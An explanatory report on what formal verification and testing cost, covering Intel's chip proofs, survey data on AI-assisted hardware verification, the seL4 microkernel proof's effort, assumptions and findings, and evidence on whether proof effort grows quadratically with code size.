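Emulation is faster than simulation because engineers configure the emulator's hardware to behave like the chip, so many parts of the design operate at the same time instead of taking turns on an ordinary processor. An emulator that ran at a million cycles per second would get through all the cycles Intel simulated for the Pentium 4 in less than three days. Engineers can therefore start an operating system and run real software before the chip exists. Many interactions between hardware and firmware first appear when they do this. Emulation is still a form of testing, so it can't check all 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a million cycles per second is a thousand times slower than a chip running at 1 GHz.

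Equivalence checking saves engineers from testing the same design twice. They describe a chip in a hardware language, then turn the description into logic gates and wiring, often changing it several times to make the chip faster or smaller. A tool can prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. If every storage element in one version has a counterpart in the other, the tool only has to show that both versions compute the same next value for each element. It can do this one clock cycle at a time, without searching through the reachable states, so it largely avoids state explosion. O'Leary says the industry uses this kind of checking widely.

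The problem is harder when the storage elements don't match, for instance because designers have spread a calculation over more cycles. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* describes a more general method that Arm and Mentor used for such cases. They compared circuits for multiplication, division and square roots with reference models. They also applied the method to a branch predictor, the unit that guesses which instructions a program will need next.

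Equivalence checking can't catch an error in the version it starts from. If the Pentium's designers had put the wrong table into their original description, comparing it with the finished circuit would have shown no difference. Comparing the circuit with a correct model of division would have found the bug.

### Proof for selected parts

The Pentium 4 was the first Intel processor for which engineers used formal verification on a large scale during development. They knew they couldn't prove the whole design correct, so they concentrated on arithmetic and on decoding instructions, where bugs had previously escaped detection. Before manufacture, they built up more than 10,000 proofs and found over 100 bugs.

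That is little more than 1 per cent of all the bugs found, but Bentley believed no other method used before manufacture would have caught about 20 of these. One was in multiplication and affected about one in 5 × 10²⁰ random pairs of numbers. A processor that tried a billion random pairs per second would hit it about once every 16,000 years. Bentley thought that this bug, or a similar one affecting addition, could have led to another recall.

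For arithmetic, Intel relies mainly on symbolic simulation, in which engineers feed variables into a circuit instead of zeros and ones. For a circuit that adds two bits, a and b, the simulation produces the formula "a and b" for the carry and "a or b, but not both" for the sum bit. A single simulation therefore covers all four input combinations. A similar calculation for a 64-bit adder covers 2¹²⁸ combinations, as long as the formulas stay small enough. Multiplication and division are harder, so Intel's engineers have to break them into steps and prove that the steps combine correctly.

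For the Core i7, Intel went further and used proof as the main way to check one of the processor's clusters before manufacture. The execution cluster does the calculations for all of the processor's more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which it breaks up ordinary instructions. Kaivola and colleagues say the work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any time. The team was about as big as an ordinary testing team for a cluster, or perhaps slightly larger. The work needed a fraction of the computing that simulation would have used.

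A new Intel processor typically involved more than 500 engineers over two or three years. If all of them worked throughout, that is at least 1,000 person-years, so the 20 person-years spent on the proof were at most 2 per cent of the total. Even at $500,000 per person-year, a deliberately high guess, the proof would have cost $10 million, about a fiftieth of what Intel paid for the division bug.

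The paper's title slightly overstates what happened. Intel still used simulation for early checks and did a moderate amount of further testing, but dropped the random tests aimed at coverage goals. Engineers also finished some proofs only after the first chips had been made.

Three bugs in the cluster reached silicon, fewer than in any other cluster, and Intel fixed them before the processor reached production quality. All three involved interactions. The first arose when a result passed directly from one unit to another, and the second when two threads changed the same setting at the same moment. In the third, the cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong. Tests of the full chip caught two further bugs that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues blame three of these five bugs on wrong specifications and two on proofs that were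 not finished in time.

They also doubt that companies can save much by proving half of a block correct and testing the other half. Engineers take coverage of known situations as a sign that their tests have probably reached unknown ones too. If they stop testing the parts they have proved, they lose that sign, so they end up running nearly the same tests. They think proof saves money when it replaces most of a block's testing.

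This was practical because the engineers could reuse proofs and methods from earlier processors, and Intel's instruction manuals gave them a detailed starting point for the specification. Execution units are also fairly self-contained, which suits symbolic simulation. The control logic was harder to verify. Its invariant had about 800 parts, largely because clock gating meant that engineers could no longer assume that every part of the circuit was running. O'Leary adds that engineers can write clear, abstract specifications for arithmetic, while the intended behaviour of most other parts is described only in English text, diagrams and tables.

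Proofs also need maintenance. According to Intel slides from 2001, engineers have to repeat formal verification whenever the design changes. But repeating it can take much less work than doing it the first time. Schubert reports that one property of the Pentium 4's memory unit took about 12 person-quarters (three person-years) to prove. Proving it for a first derivative of the chip took 5 person-quarters, and for a second only 1.5, although the logic had become more complex. Intel had switched to a more powerful tool after the first proof, so reuse explains only part of the saving. By 2021, thorough proof of execution units had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola's *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*.

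### AI tools

Most chip projects now use some form of AI in verification, but few use it throughout. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 per cent of the 604 participants reported using AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, and 9.0 per cent described it as broadly integrated. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the share using language models may be lower than 82.8 per cent.

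Participants mainly use AI to find the causes of failed tests, write tests and analyse coverage. The benefits they mention most often are higher productivity and faster debugging. They see the main barriers as connecting AI to their existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results, rather than cost.

These are participants' impressions, and Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, gives no measured savings in hours or money. It does advise managers to track how long it takes to find the cause of a failure, which would be a good start, especially if they compared similar projects with and without AI.

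Debugging is a sensible place to look for savings, because it took 41 per cent of verification engineers' time in 2020. If AI tools halved that, these engineers would save about a fifth of their time. The 2026 figures for project time and late projects show no saving of that size, but AI could still be helping if companies use the time it saves to check more.

### Verification time as a budget decision

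Verification's share of project time is a poor measure of how much verification a chip needs, because testing has no natural end. When Intel sent the Pentium 4 to the factory, a quarter of the listed conditions between units had never occurred in its tests. More than a year earlier, the team had agreed on criteria for this step, and it tracked cycles run, coverage gained and bugs still being found. Kaivola and colleagues likewise say the choice between proof and testing ultimately depends on how much risk a company will accept.

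The share of time spent on verification is therefore largely a budget decision. If chips need more checking than the budget allows, the share can stay flat, as it did from 2010 to 2020, while more faults escape and more chips need respins. First-silicon success did fall between 2016 and 2022. Foster also found that small designs, which succeed less often, tend to have fewer verification engineers per designer, and he suggests this as one possible reason.

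But logic faults became a less common cause of respins between 2012 and 2018, and Siemens attributed the falling success rate to other kinds of faults. If too little checking of logic were the main problem, logic faults should have caused more respins. SemiWiki reports that they were still the most common cause in the 2022 survey, ahead of analogue faults and power consumption, but that ranking doesn't show whether they had become more or less common.

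In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster argues that chip design has also spread to carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands, which lack the experience of traditional chip makers. If so, the average success rate could fall without experienced companies doing any worse. But he also says that the newcomers underestimate how much verification they need, so this explanation is partly about budgets. He thinks experienced companies are struggling too, with more complicated packaging and chips assembled from several pieces.

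Companies may also find some faults by testing real chips. Intel wanted the first Pentium 4 chips to be able to start an operating system, and then took another ten months to get the processor ready for production. The Core i7 ran at 2.66 GHz, about a billion times faster than a simulation of the full chip, so a few minutes on a real chip could cover as many cycles as all the earlier simulation. A company that plans for a second version may reasonably stop simulating earlier. This is less attractive when a set of masks, the templates used to print a chip, costs tens of millions of dollars, as Foster says it does for the most advanced chips.

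The budget explanation is most plausible for faults that more checking could have caught before manufacture. It can't account for the decline up to 2018, which other kinds of faults caused, and the later figures are hard to use because recruitment changed in 2024. A better test would track the share of all projects that need a respin because of a logic fault, separately for experienced companies and newcomers. If that share rose among experienced companies while their verification time stayed flat, it would be good evidence that the amount of checking needed had outgrown the budget.

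## What was proved about the seL4 kernel, and what did it cost?

Researchers in Sydney proved that most of the seL4 kernel, about 7,500 lines of C code, does only what a mathematical specification allows. The proof took about 20 person-years (a person-year is one person's work for a year). Nine of those went into tools that later projects could reuse. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

A proof has a natural end, unlike chip testing. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle, which lets people write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't found yet. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

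### A kernel small enough to prove

A kernel controls the hardware directly, so one fault in it can damage everything else on the machine. A microkernel reduces this risk by leaving out everything that can run as an ordinary program, including file systems, network software and device drivers. It also stops these programs from interfering with one another. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its proof was finished, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created it.

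seL4 does little more than run tasks, pass messages between programs, control which memory each program can use, and forward signals from devices. For almost every request, a program needs a capability, a token that it can't forge and that grants particular rights to a particular object. For example, one program may hold a capability to read a block of memory, while another holds one to write to it.

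The seL4 kernel is short but not simple. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, defines a microkernel as the "black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". Almost everything in seL4 depends on everything else, so the team couldn't divide it into parts and prove each one separately.

They could, however, design it to make the proof easier. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain the main choices. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly switched off, so a proof about one operation rarely has to cover the case where another starts halfway through. The kernel handles most requests in two phases. It first checks whether the request is valid, without changing anything, and then carries it out in a phase that can't fail.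 It also leaves decisions about dividing up memory to ordinary programs.

These choices make seL4 slower to respond to devices. By a deliberately cautious calculation, the kernel could take up to 481 microseconds to respond to an interrupt, though the longest delay the team measured was 95 microseconds. They think delays could be about ten times shorter, but only if operations could pause at more points, which would require difficult proofs. Message passing, which matters most for a microkernel's speed, is slowed much less. It takes 227 processor cycles in the proved kernel, compared with 206 in a similar kernel without a proof and 188 in the team's own best unproved version.

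### From the specification to the machine code

The team linked four descriptions of the kernel by refinement, each more detailed than the last.

The abstract specification states what every request does, down to the format of its arguments and error messages, but not how the kernel does it. Where several choices would be acceptable, such as which ready task to run next, the specification allows any of them.

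The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a high-level programming language, and translated it into Isabelle automatically. Before anyone had proved anything, developers could run real programs on the prototype with a simulated processor. At this level, the kernel keeps a queue of tasks for each priority. The queues partly duplicate information that the kernel stores with each task, so the team had to prove that the two always agree.

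The third level is the C code, which the team wrote by hand. They didn't use the Haskell version as the final kernel because Haskell programs need support software much larger than seL4. To keep the proof manageable, the programmers avoided some features of C, such as pointers to local variables.

The fourth level is the machine code that the processor runs.

To prove a refinement, the team first defined which detailed states represent which abstract ones. For example, a chain of pointers might represent a set of tasks. They then showed that for every step the detailed kernel can take, the abstract kernel has a matching step that leads to a matching state. If the two kernels start in matching states, their states therefore match after every step. For example, when the detailed kernel switches to the first ready task in a queue, the abstract kernel could have chosen the same task. But this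 holds only if the queue entry points to a task, and not to memory that another operation has since reused, so the proof needs an invariant that rules out such reuse.

The team proved more than 150 invariants. One group of them makes it safe to reuse memory. Before the kernel reuses a block, it has to know that nothing still refers to an object stored there. Searching the whole memory would be slow, so the kernel only checks a tree that records which capabilities came from which. If the capability for the block has no descendants, the kernel goes ahead. That quick check is safe because of several invariants:

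- Every object that refers to other objects has a capability somewhere.
- Any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability.
- If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first.

So if there are no descendants, no object in the block refers to anything, and nothing can refer to it. Every other kernel operation must preserve these conditions too, even if it is unrelated to reusing memory.

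The result holds for any program running on the kernel, including a malicious one, because the model lets programs make any change to the memory they can access. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, enter an infinite loop or overrun a buffer.

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so users still had to trust the compiler. The team later removed most of that need with a tool that translates both the C and the machine code into a common form. Automatic solvers prove, one function at a time, that the two agree. At a moderate level of compiler optimisation, this worked for all the C functions in the original proof except a few that control the hardware directly. At the higher level the team normally uses, it had worked for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Staying at the moderate level made the measured system calls 15 to 38 per cent slower.

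The team found no faults in the compiler this way. When they switched to CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, the verified kernel crashed at first. The scripts that combine the compiled pieces into one program had relied on how the previous compiler behaved, and neither proof covered the scripts.

### What the proofs assume

| Part of the system | Assumption in 2009 | Later changes |
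|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Correct | Replaced by proofs about the machine code on some processors |
| Assembly code, about 600 lines | Correct | Still an assumption |
| Start-up code, about 1,200 lines | Correct | Still outside the proofs |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly | Still an assumption in 2014 |
| Processor and memory | Work as described | Some proofs now use a detailed model of the processor's instructions |
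| Timing | Not in the model | Separate analysis of the longest delays, but no proof against timing channels |

The current gaps listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* also include debugging interfaces and the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. The second gap matters because many devices write to memory without going through the processor, and the security proofs effectively assume that they don't.

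A timing channel lets a program learn a secret from how long something takes. For example, a program might detect that its data has become slower to read because another program has displaced it from the cache. The models don't include time or caches, so the proofs can't rule out timing channels. In a March 2026 article also titled *seL4*, Heiser reports that work on the problem is in progress. He adds that the proofs guarantee nothing if the hardware is faulty or an attacker can make it misbehave, for instance by reading the same memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change.

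Hardware doesn't always match the model, even without an attacker. On one development board, Klein and colleagues often saw interrupts that the kernel had switched off. The formal model rules this out, so under the model the code that handles such interrupts could never run, and a programmer might reasonably delete it. The team could change the model to allow the faulty behaviour, but only once they knew about it.

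Testing depends on assumptions too. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, points out that testers assume their inputs resemble those in real use. Even tests with full coverage could miss wrong data in the address translation tables, for example.

In an attack exercise on an unmanned Boeing helicopter that used seL4, the attackers started with full control of a Linux system running on top of the kernel but couldn't break out of it to affect the rest of the helicopter. The same attackers had succeeded against versions of the project's test vehicles without these protections. This is decent evidence that the proof's assumptions are realistic for one carefully designed system, though one failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one.

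### How many person-years?

Klein and colleagues give the effort for each part of the work up to 2014:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| **Building the kernel** | **2.2** |
| Reusable tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement (abstract to executable specification) | 8 |
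| Second refinement (executable specification to C) | 3 |
| **Correctness proof** | **20.5** |
| Faster route for common messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Machine code | 2 |
| More abstract model for setting up systems | 2 |
| **Everything** | **about 31** |

The team recorded each person's work week by week for most of the later proofs. The figures for the kernel, the correctness proof and the machine code are rough estimates, so 20.5 person-years is probably not accurate to the half year.

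About 80 per cent of the work on the first refinement, or 6.4 person-years, went into invariants. Showing that the two specifications matched took the remaining 20 per cent. The second refinement took less work because it needed very few new invariants and the Haskell prototype already contained most of the kernel's details.

People often summarise the effort as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser objects to both numbers in a blog post. The 20 person-years include the nine spent on tools, such as libraries for reasoning about fixed-size numbers, which leaves about 11 for seL4 itself. The 200,000 lines include proofs that a program generated, and people wrote only 165,000 by hand. For 8,500 lines of C, counting only the handwritten lines lowers the ratio of lines of proof to lines of code from about 24 to 19.

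People who repeat the usual summary aren't entirely to blame, because the Trustworthy Systems page describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, and Heiser's own 2026 article gives 11 person-years together with 200,000 lines. The right number of person-years depends on whether a team has to invent its tools. If it does, it would expect something closer to 20, about nine times the effort of building the kernel. With existing tools, 11 is a better guide, or five times the effort of building the kernel.

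### Cost per line, compared with other software

Klein and colleagues put the cost of building and proving seL4 at $362 per line of code. They forecast that doing the same for a new kernel, with the same methods, would take 8 person-years and cost $127 per line. Reaching that lower cost would probably require a team that already knows the methods well.

| Kernel or estimate | Person-years | Cost per line |
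|---|---|---|
| seL4 with proof and tools | 22.7 | $362 |
| seL4 with proof, without the nine person-years for tools | 13.7 | about $218 |
| Similar kernel with proof, estimated | 8 | $127 |
| Pistachio, a related microkernel without a proof | about 6 | – |
| Ordinary kernel of seL4's size, estimated from its line count | 4 | – |
| Software certified to a high security standard, rule of thumb | – | $1,000 |

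The extra cost of proof depends heavily on which rows one compares. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* says seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, which is roughly 22.7 divided by 4. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) compares seL4 with Pistachio, leaves out the tools, and puts the factor at only two to three, which fits 13.7 divided by 6. The post also puts the cost without tools at less than $400 per line, although the $362 in the 2014 paper includes them. If the forecast of 8 person-years is right, a second proved kernel would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one.

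The comparison with certified software favours proof more, but it is also weaker. The figure of $1,000 per line is an industry rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. Green Hills, a company that sells a certified microkernel, estimated that its own costs were about the same. (The team's first paper on the proof gave $10,000 per line for certification, which they later said was a typo.) But Green Hills's estimate includes evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figure leaves out. A company that needs a certificate would have to pay for these on top of the proof.

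But a certificate guarantees less than a proof like seL4's. Klein and colleagues note that even EAL7, the highest level, doesn't require a formal proof linking the code to the design. So it's fair to conclude that proof gave seL4 stronger assurance than a certificate would have, and that certified software often costs more. It's harder to say how much a company would save by choosing proof.

### What the proof found

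The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them fixed bugs in the design or the algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were operations that broke an invariant halfway through, and missing checks on a program's input.

The C code then had 160 defects. Sixteen were found before the proof of the C code had properly begun, when students used the kernel and developers adapted it to another type of processor. The proof exposed the other 144. For example, the hardware used 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero. None of these 144 defects came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already proved the algorithms correct in the first refinement. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or updates that someone had forgotten to make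 everywhere.

Nobody had tested the C code systematically, and the programmers had written the first version in three weeks. More testing would surely have found many of the simple mistakes, so the counts of 16 and 144 don't show that testing finds only a tenth of the bugs.

The bugs in the Haskell prototype are better evidence that proof finds errors that testing misses. Developers had tested the prototype relatively well, yet a surprisingly large share of the bugs that the first refinement exposed were simple typos. Many of the bugs, including some with trivial causes, could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

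Another example is the faster route for common messages. The team had already optimised it and published its speed, 224 cycles per message, when the proof revealed a few bugs in rare cases. The fixes added checks that raised the figure to 259 cycles, and further optimisation lowered it to 227.

### Why the security proofs were cheaper

The correctness proof doesn't show that the specification itself is secure, so the team then proved that a program can't change anything without permission (integrity) and can't read or infer information without permission (confidentiality).

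Proving integrity took 7.4 person-months and 10,500 lines of proof. It took so little work because the team could use the abstract specification and ignore the C code. Suppose the specification never lets program A overwrite program B's memory without permission. The C code does only what the specification allows, so it can't let A do this either, and nobody has to think about queues and pointers again. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

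Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months because it doesn't carry over to the code so easily. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to set a variable that A can see to either 0 or 1. A programmer could then write:

`if (secret) visible = 0; else visible = 1;`

This code never breaks the specification, since 0 and 1 are both allowed. But A can work out B's secret by reading the variable. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs in which B's secret differs and checking whether A sees a difference.

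So the team removed from the abstract specification every choice whose outcome a program could see, and wrote in what the kernel actually does. This and the repairs to the earlier proofs took 18.5 person-months. Another 1.8 went into a new scheduler, because the old one could let one group of programs influence when another group ran. The new one runs the groups in a fixed order. The confidentiality proofs took the remaining 20.4 person-months.

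Klein and colleagues think that proving confidentiality on the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years, about six times as long as their proof took. Nobody has done either proof both ways, so these savings are the team's own estimates. The savings also depend on doing the correctness proof first, but an organisation that wants several guarantees about the same code can spread the effort of that proof over all of them.

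The security proofs led to few other changes in the code, but they revealed ways for information to leak that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team ruled out most of these leaks by restricting how people may configure the kernel. For example, to ensure confidentiality, a system has to switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers must keep checking whether their device needs attention.

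### The proofs in 2026

The original proof covered one type of 32-bit Arm processor. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that by 2022 the team had also completed proofs for 64-bit x86 and RISC-V processors. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original project, proved functional correctness and integrity for 64-bit Arm, then completed the confidentiality proof in 2026. However, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists machine-code proofs only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, so users of the other processors apparently still have to trust the compiler.

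The other big advance of 2026 is a proof of functional correctness for a version of seL4 that lets safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. This version can, for example, limit a network driver to a fixed share of the processor's time so that a car's control software always meets its deadlines. It changes much of the kernel. In March, Heiser expected its verification to last until 2027. Proofcraft has since completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V and plans to adapt it to 64-bit Arm.

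All of these proofs still cover only one processor core, although most modern processors have several. On one core, the kernel and the programs take turns, but with two cores, a program can run on one while the kernel runs on the other, or both cores can be in the kernel at once. Two programs can also run at once, but Lewis (2024) treats that as a matter for the design of the whole system, not for the kernel proof. The current plan is to prove a version with a separate copy of the kernel for each core. Researchers are also working on kernels that several cores share. Colvin, Hayes and colleagues verified a lock for such kernels in *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures*, taking into account that modern processors may execute instructions out of order.

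The proofs have grown far more than the kernel. They grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 by 2014, including specifications, and to well over a million by 2026. The kernel now has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Much of the growth comes from proving more properties and covering more processors. The team also has to repair the proofs whenever it changes the kernel.

Many users run versions of seL4 that nobody has proved correct. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 doesn't give someone a verified kernel. In 2024, the proofs covered 18 of 32 configurations, according to slides from a seL4 Foundation conference.

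The difference became important in 2026, when the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 with security fixes. Most of the work went into unproved configurations and the parts of proved configurations that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of the problems. The announcement mentions no fault in proved code, as one would expect if the proofs are sound. This suggests that people who rely on seL4 should focus their ordinary testing and audits on the code the proofs don't cover.

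## Does proof effort grow faster than the code?

For a system like seL4, whose parts depend heavily on one another, proof effort probably does grow faster than the code, but nobody has measured how much faster. The usual claim is that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If so, proving a kernel ten times as large as seL4 would take a hundred times as much work. The claim combines three findings about Isabelle proofs, most of them from seL4, and the inferences connecting them are weaker than the findings themselves. When the team later changed seL4, the effort of updating the proof depended more on how many invariants the change affected than on how much code had changed.

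### Specification size and code size

In seL4, longer specifications go with longer code. In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) took each function that programs can call in the kernel and counted the lines of the specifications and C code that the function uses. Klein and colleagues give a correlation of 0.92 between the abstract specification and the C code, and 0.95 between the executable specification and the C code, where 1 would be a perfect match. Function points, a standard way to estimate a program's size from what its users need, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the C code, which could easily be chance.

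Klein and colleagues call the relation between specification and code linear. That's plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. The 0.92 is labelled "rho", which usually denotes a rank correlation. A rank correlation measures only how closely two quantities put the functions in the same order, so it would be just as high if the code grew with the square of the specification. The data points also all come from one kernel, and they aren't independent, because code shared by several functions is counted for each of them.

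### Proof size and effort

People seem to write long proofs about as fast per line as short ones. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) examined nine projects connected with seL4 and found a strong linear relation between person-weeks of work and lines of proof. Klein and colleagues describe the data as six proofs and three specifications, and report that a straight line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in effort. A straight line fitted equally well when the researchers compared the effort people reported for 24 individual contributions with the number of lines they had changed. The two lines have quite different slopes, probably because the count of changed lines includes proofs that people later replaced.

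The correctness and integrity proofs allow a rough check. Excluding work on tools, the team wrote about 1,250 lines of the correctness proof per person-month and about 1,400 lines of the integrity proof. These speeds are similar even though the correctness proof is 16 times as long. The same group wrote both proofs, so other teams may well be faster or slower.

### Statement size and proof size

The quadratic part of the claim comes from *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015). The study covered 15,018 lemmas, the smaller results that make up a large proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proof and two projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of work in Isabelle. In each project, the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of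 the size of the lemma's statement.

Both sizes are cumulative (Matichuk 2018, *Automation for Proof Engineering*). The proof size of a lemma includes the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on in the same project, each counted once. Otherwise, a lemma that follows in one line from a theorem with a long proof would look easy. The statement size is the number of defined concepts in the statement plus all the concepts in their definitions, each counted once. If A takes 100 concepts to define and B takes 200 others, a one-line statement about A and B has a size of a little over 300.

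Some statements mention concepts that their proofs don't need. For example, "C is false or C is true" holds whatever C means, but if C takes 300 concepts to define, the statement has a raw size of about 300. Matichuk therefore also used the idealised statement size, which is the size of the statement's most general form for which its proof still works. In this example it is 2, for "not" and "or". No algorithm can compute the idealised size in every case, so he approximated it by leaving out each concept whose definition the proof never uses.

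The table shows how well a quadratic curve fits each project. An R² of 1 means the curve fits perfectly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. The last column is the number by which the curve multiplies the square of the idealised size.

| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size | Coefficient of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants of the abstract specification | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.043 |
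| seL4, first refinement | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 | 0.017 |
| seL4, integrity | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.006 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 | 0.008 |
| JinjaThreads, about a language similar to Java | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 | 0.117 |
| SATSolverVerification, about programs that solve logical formulas | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 4.123 |

The idealised size made the biggest difference for confidentiality. A cluster of lemmas there referred to the whole abstract specification, so their raw size was about 2,000, even though they were general facts that needed almost no proof.

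Some of this improvement was bound to happen. A very short proof can't use many definitions, so its lemma automatically has a small idealised size. The idealised size is also known only after someone has finished the proof, so it can't be used for a forecast. Klein and colleagues think an engineer could approximate it in advance by removing definitions that are obviously unrelated, but they don't test this.

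Matichuk also tried a straight line, an exponential curve and a cubic one. The first two fitted badly, and the cubic was barely better than the quadratic. He doesn't report a fit that let the exponent vary. So there is good evidence that proof size grows faster than statement size within these projects, but he chose the exponent of 2, and the best value might be somewhat higher or lower.

### From lemmas to whole systems

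If code grows in proportion to the specification, proofs grow with the square of the specification, and effort grows in proportion to the proofs, then effort grows with the square of the code. Klein and colleagues are cautious about this argument, saying that the results seem to indicate a quadratic relation between specification and effort but that the claim needs more work. Matichuk is bolder in his abstract, where he says he demonstrated that the required effort grows quadratically with the size of the specification.

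One problem is that the studies define "size" differently. Staples and colleagues counted lines of specification for each function that programs can call, while Matichuk counted concepts in each lemma. He argues that the number of concepts should grow in proportion to the lines of code, but concedes that he didn't measure this. The seL4 team also didn't record effort for each function, so nobody can compare the size of a function's specification with the effort spent on that function.

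The quadratic result also leaves out the proof that connects seL4's executable specification to its C code. All four seL4 proofs in the table concern the abstract and executable specifications. The C proof needed few new invariants, so the effort it takes may grow more slowly.

The biggest gap is between a lemma and a system. Someone planning a project wants to know the size of the proof of its final theorem, which includes all the lemmas that theorem needs. Matichuk gives this size for each project, so it can be compared with the value from his fitted curve:

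| Project | Idealised size of the final theorem | Lines in its proof | Lines according to the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants | 949 | 32,214 | about 34,900 |
| seL4, first refinement | 1,746 | 67,856 | about 57,100 |
| seL4, integrity | 1,083 | 8,116 | about 6,100 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 1,323 | 19,579 | about 9,200 |
| JinjaThreads | 453 | 39,821 | about 16,900 |
| SATSolverVerification | 57 | 21,788 | about 9,200 |

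For three of the six projects, the curve gives less than half the real number of lines, even though Matichuk fitted it to lemmas from the same project. A final theorem can have a fairly short statement and still depend on many separate arguments, so it isn't a typical lemma.

The quadratic pattern also doesn't hold across projects. The statement of SATSolverVerification's final theorem is only a nineteenth the size of the one for integrity, but its proof is more than twice as long. Integrity's proof was short partly because it could use invariants that the team had already proved, which Matichuk didn't count again. The coefficients in the earlier table also differ by a factor of almost 700, so a manager who didn't know which one applied couldn't turn a specification's size into a useful estimate.

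The number of lemmas makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the proofs of large lemmas include those of smaller ones. Matichuk has six data points for comparing whole systems, four of them from the same kernel.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Later the same year, Blanchette, Haslbeck, Matichuk and colleagues ran a wider test in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*. They fitted the same kind of curve to the whole archive, which then held 215 entries with 64,497 lemmas.

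| Fit with idealised size | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| R² above 0.7 | 50 |
| R² between 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 |
| R² below 0.5, or too few lemmas to fit a curve | about half of the archive |

The entries with the best fits mostly concern software verification. Klein and colleagues take this as further evidence that the quadratic relation holds for software proofs, though not for formal proofs in general. That's reasonable, but the evidence is limited. The archive lists 146 of its 215 entries under computer science, so even if all 50 good fits were among them, the curve would fit only about a third of them well.

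Statement size sometimes fails as a measure. In the entry Psi-Calculi, which describes a family of formal languages, nearly every lemma mentions the definition of the language. This definition is so large that most of the statements are almost the same size. No curve based on statement size could therefore separate the lemmas with long proofs from those with short ones.

Even among the good fits, the coefficients range from 0.07 to 21.29. Blanchette and colleagues conclude that this measure alone is not enough to estimate the size of a proof, although it may be useful in combination with others.

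All of these entries use Isabelle, in which people guide most proofs themselves. Heiser notes on microkerneldude that the relation may not hold when a solver automates much of the proof. He still finds a quadratic relation intuitive, because the effort depends both on how much stored information can affect a piece of code and on how much other code can change that information.

### Why one invariant concerns every operation

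Matichuk's explanation for the pattern is that every operation has to preserve every invariant, so proving n properties of k lines of code takes roughly n × k lines of proof. A kernel with ten operations and ten invariants needs 100 small proofs, one for each combination. If both numbers double, it needs 400. Matichuk says other members of the seL4 team had already guessed that the effort was quadratic in the size of the kernel, and he sees his data as support for their guess.

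But n × k grows with the square of the code size only if the number of properties grows in proportion to the code. In a kernel it plausibly does, because a new feature often brings a new data structure with its own invariants. If engineers only want to prove that a program never divides by zero, they have one property however long the program gets, so doubling the code should roughly double the work.

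The combinations also vary widely in difficulty. An operation that never touches the list of waiting tasks can't break an invariant about that list, and a proof tool can often prove such a case automatically. People spend their time on the operations and invariants that affect each other. If each new operation affects only a few invariants, human effort can grow almost linearly even though the number of combinations grows quadratically. But invariants took up most of the effort in seL4's first refinement, so a large number of combinations evidently needed human work.

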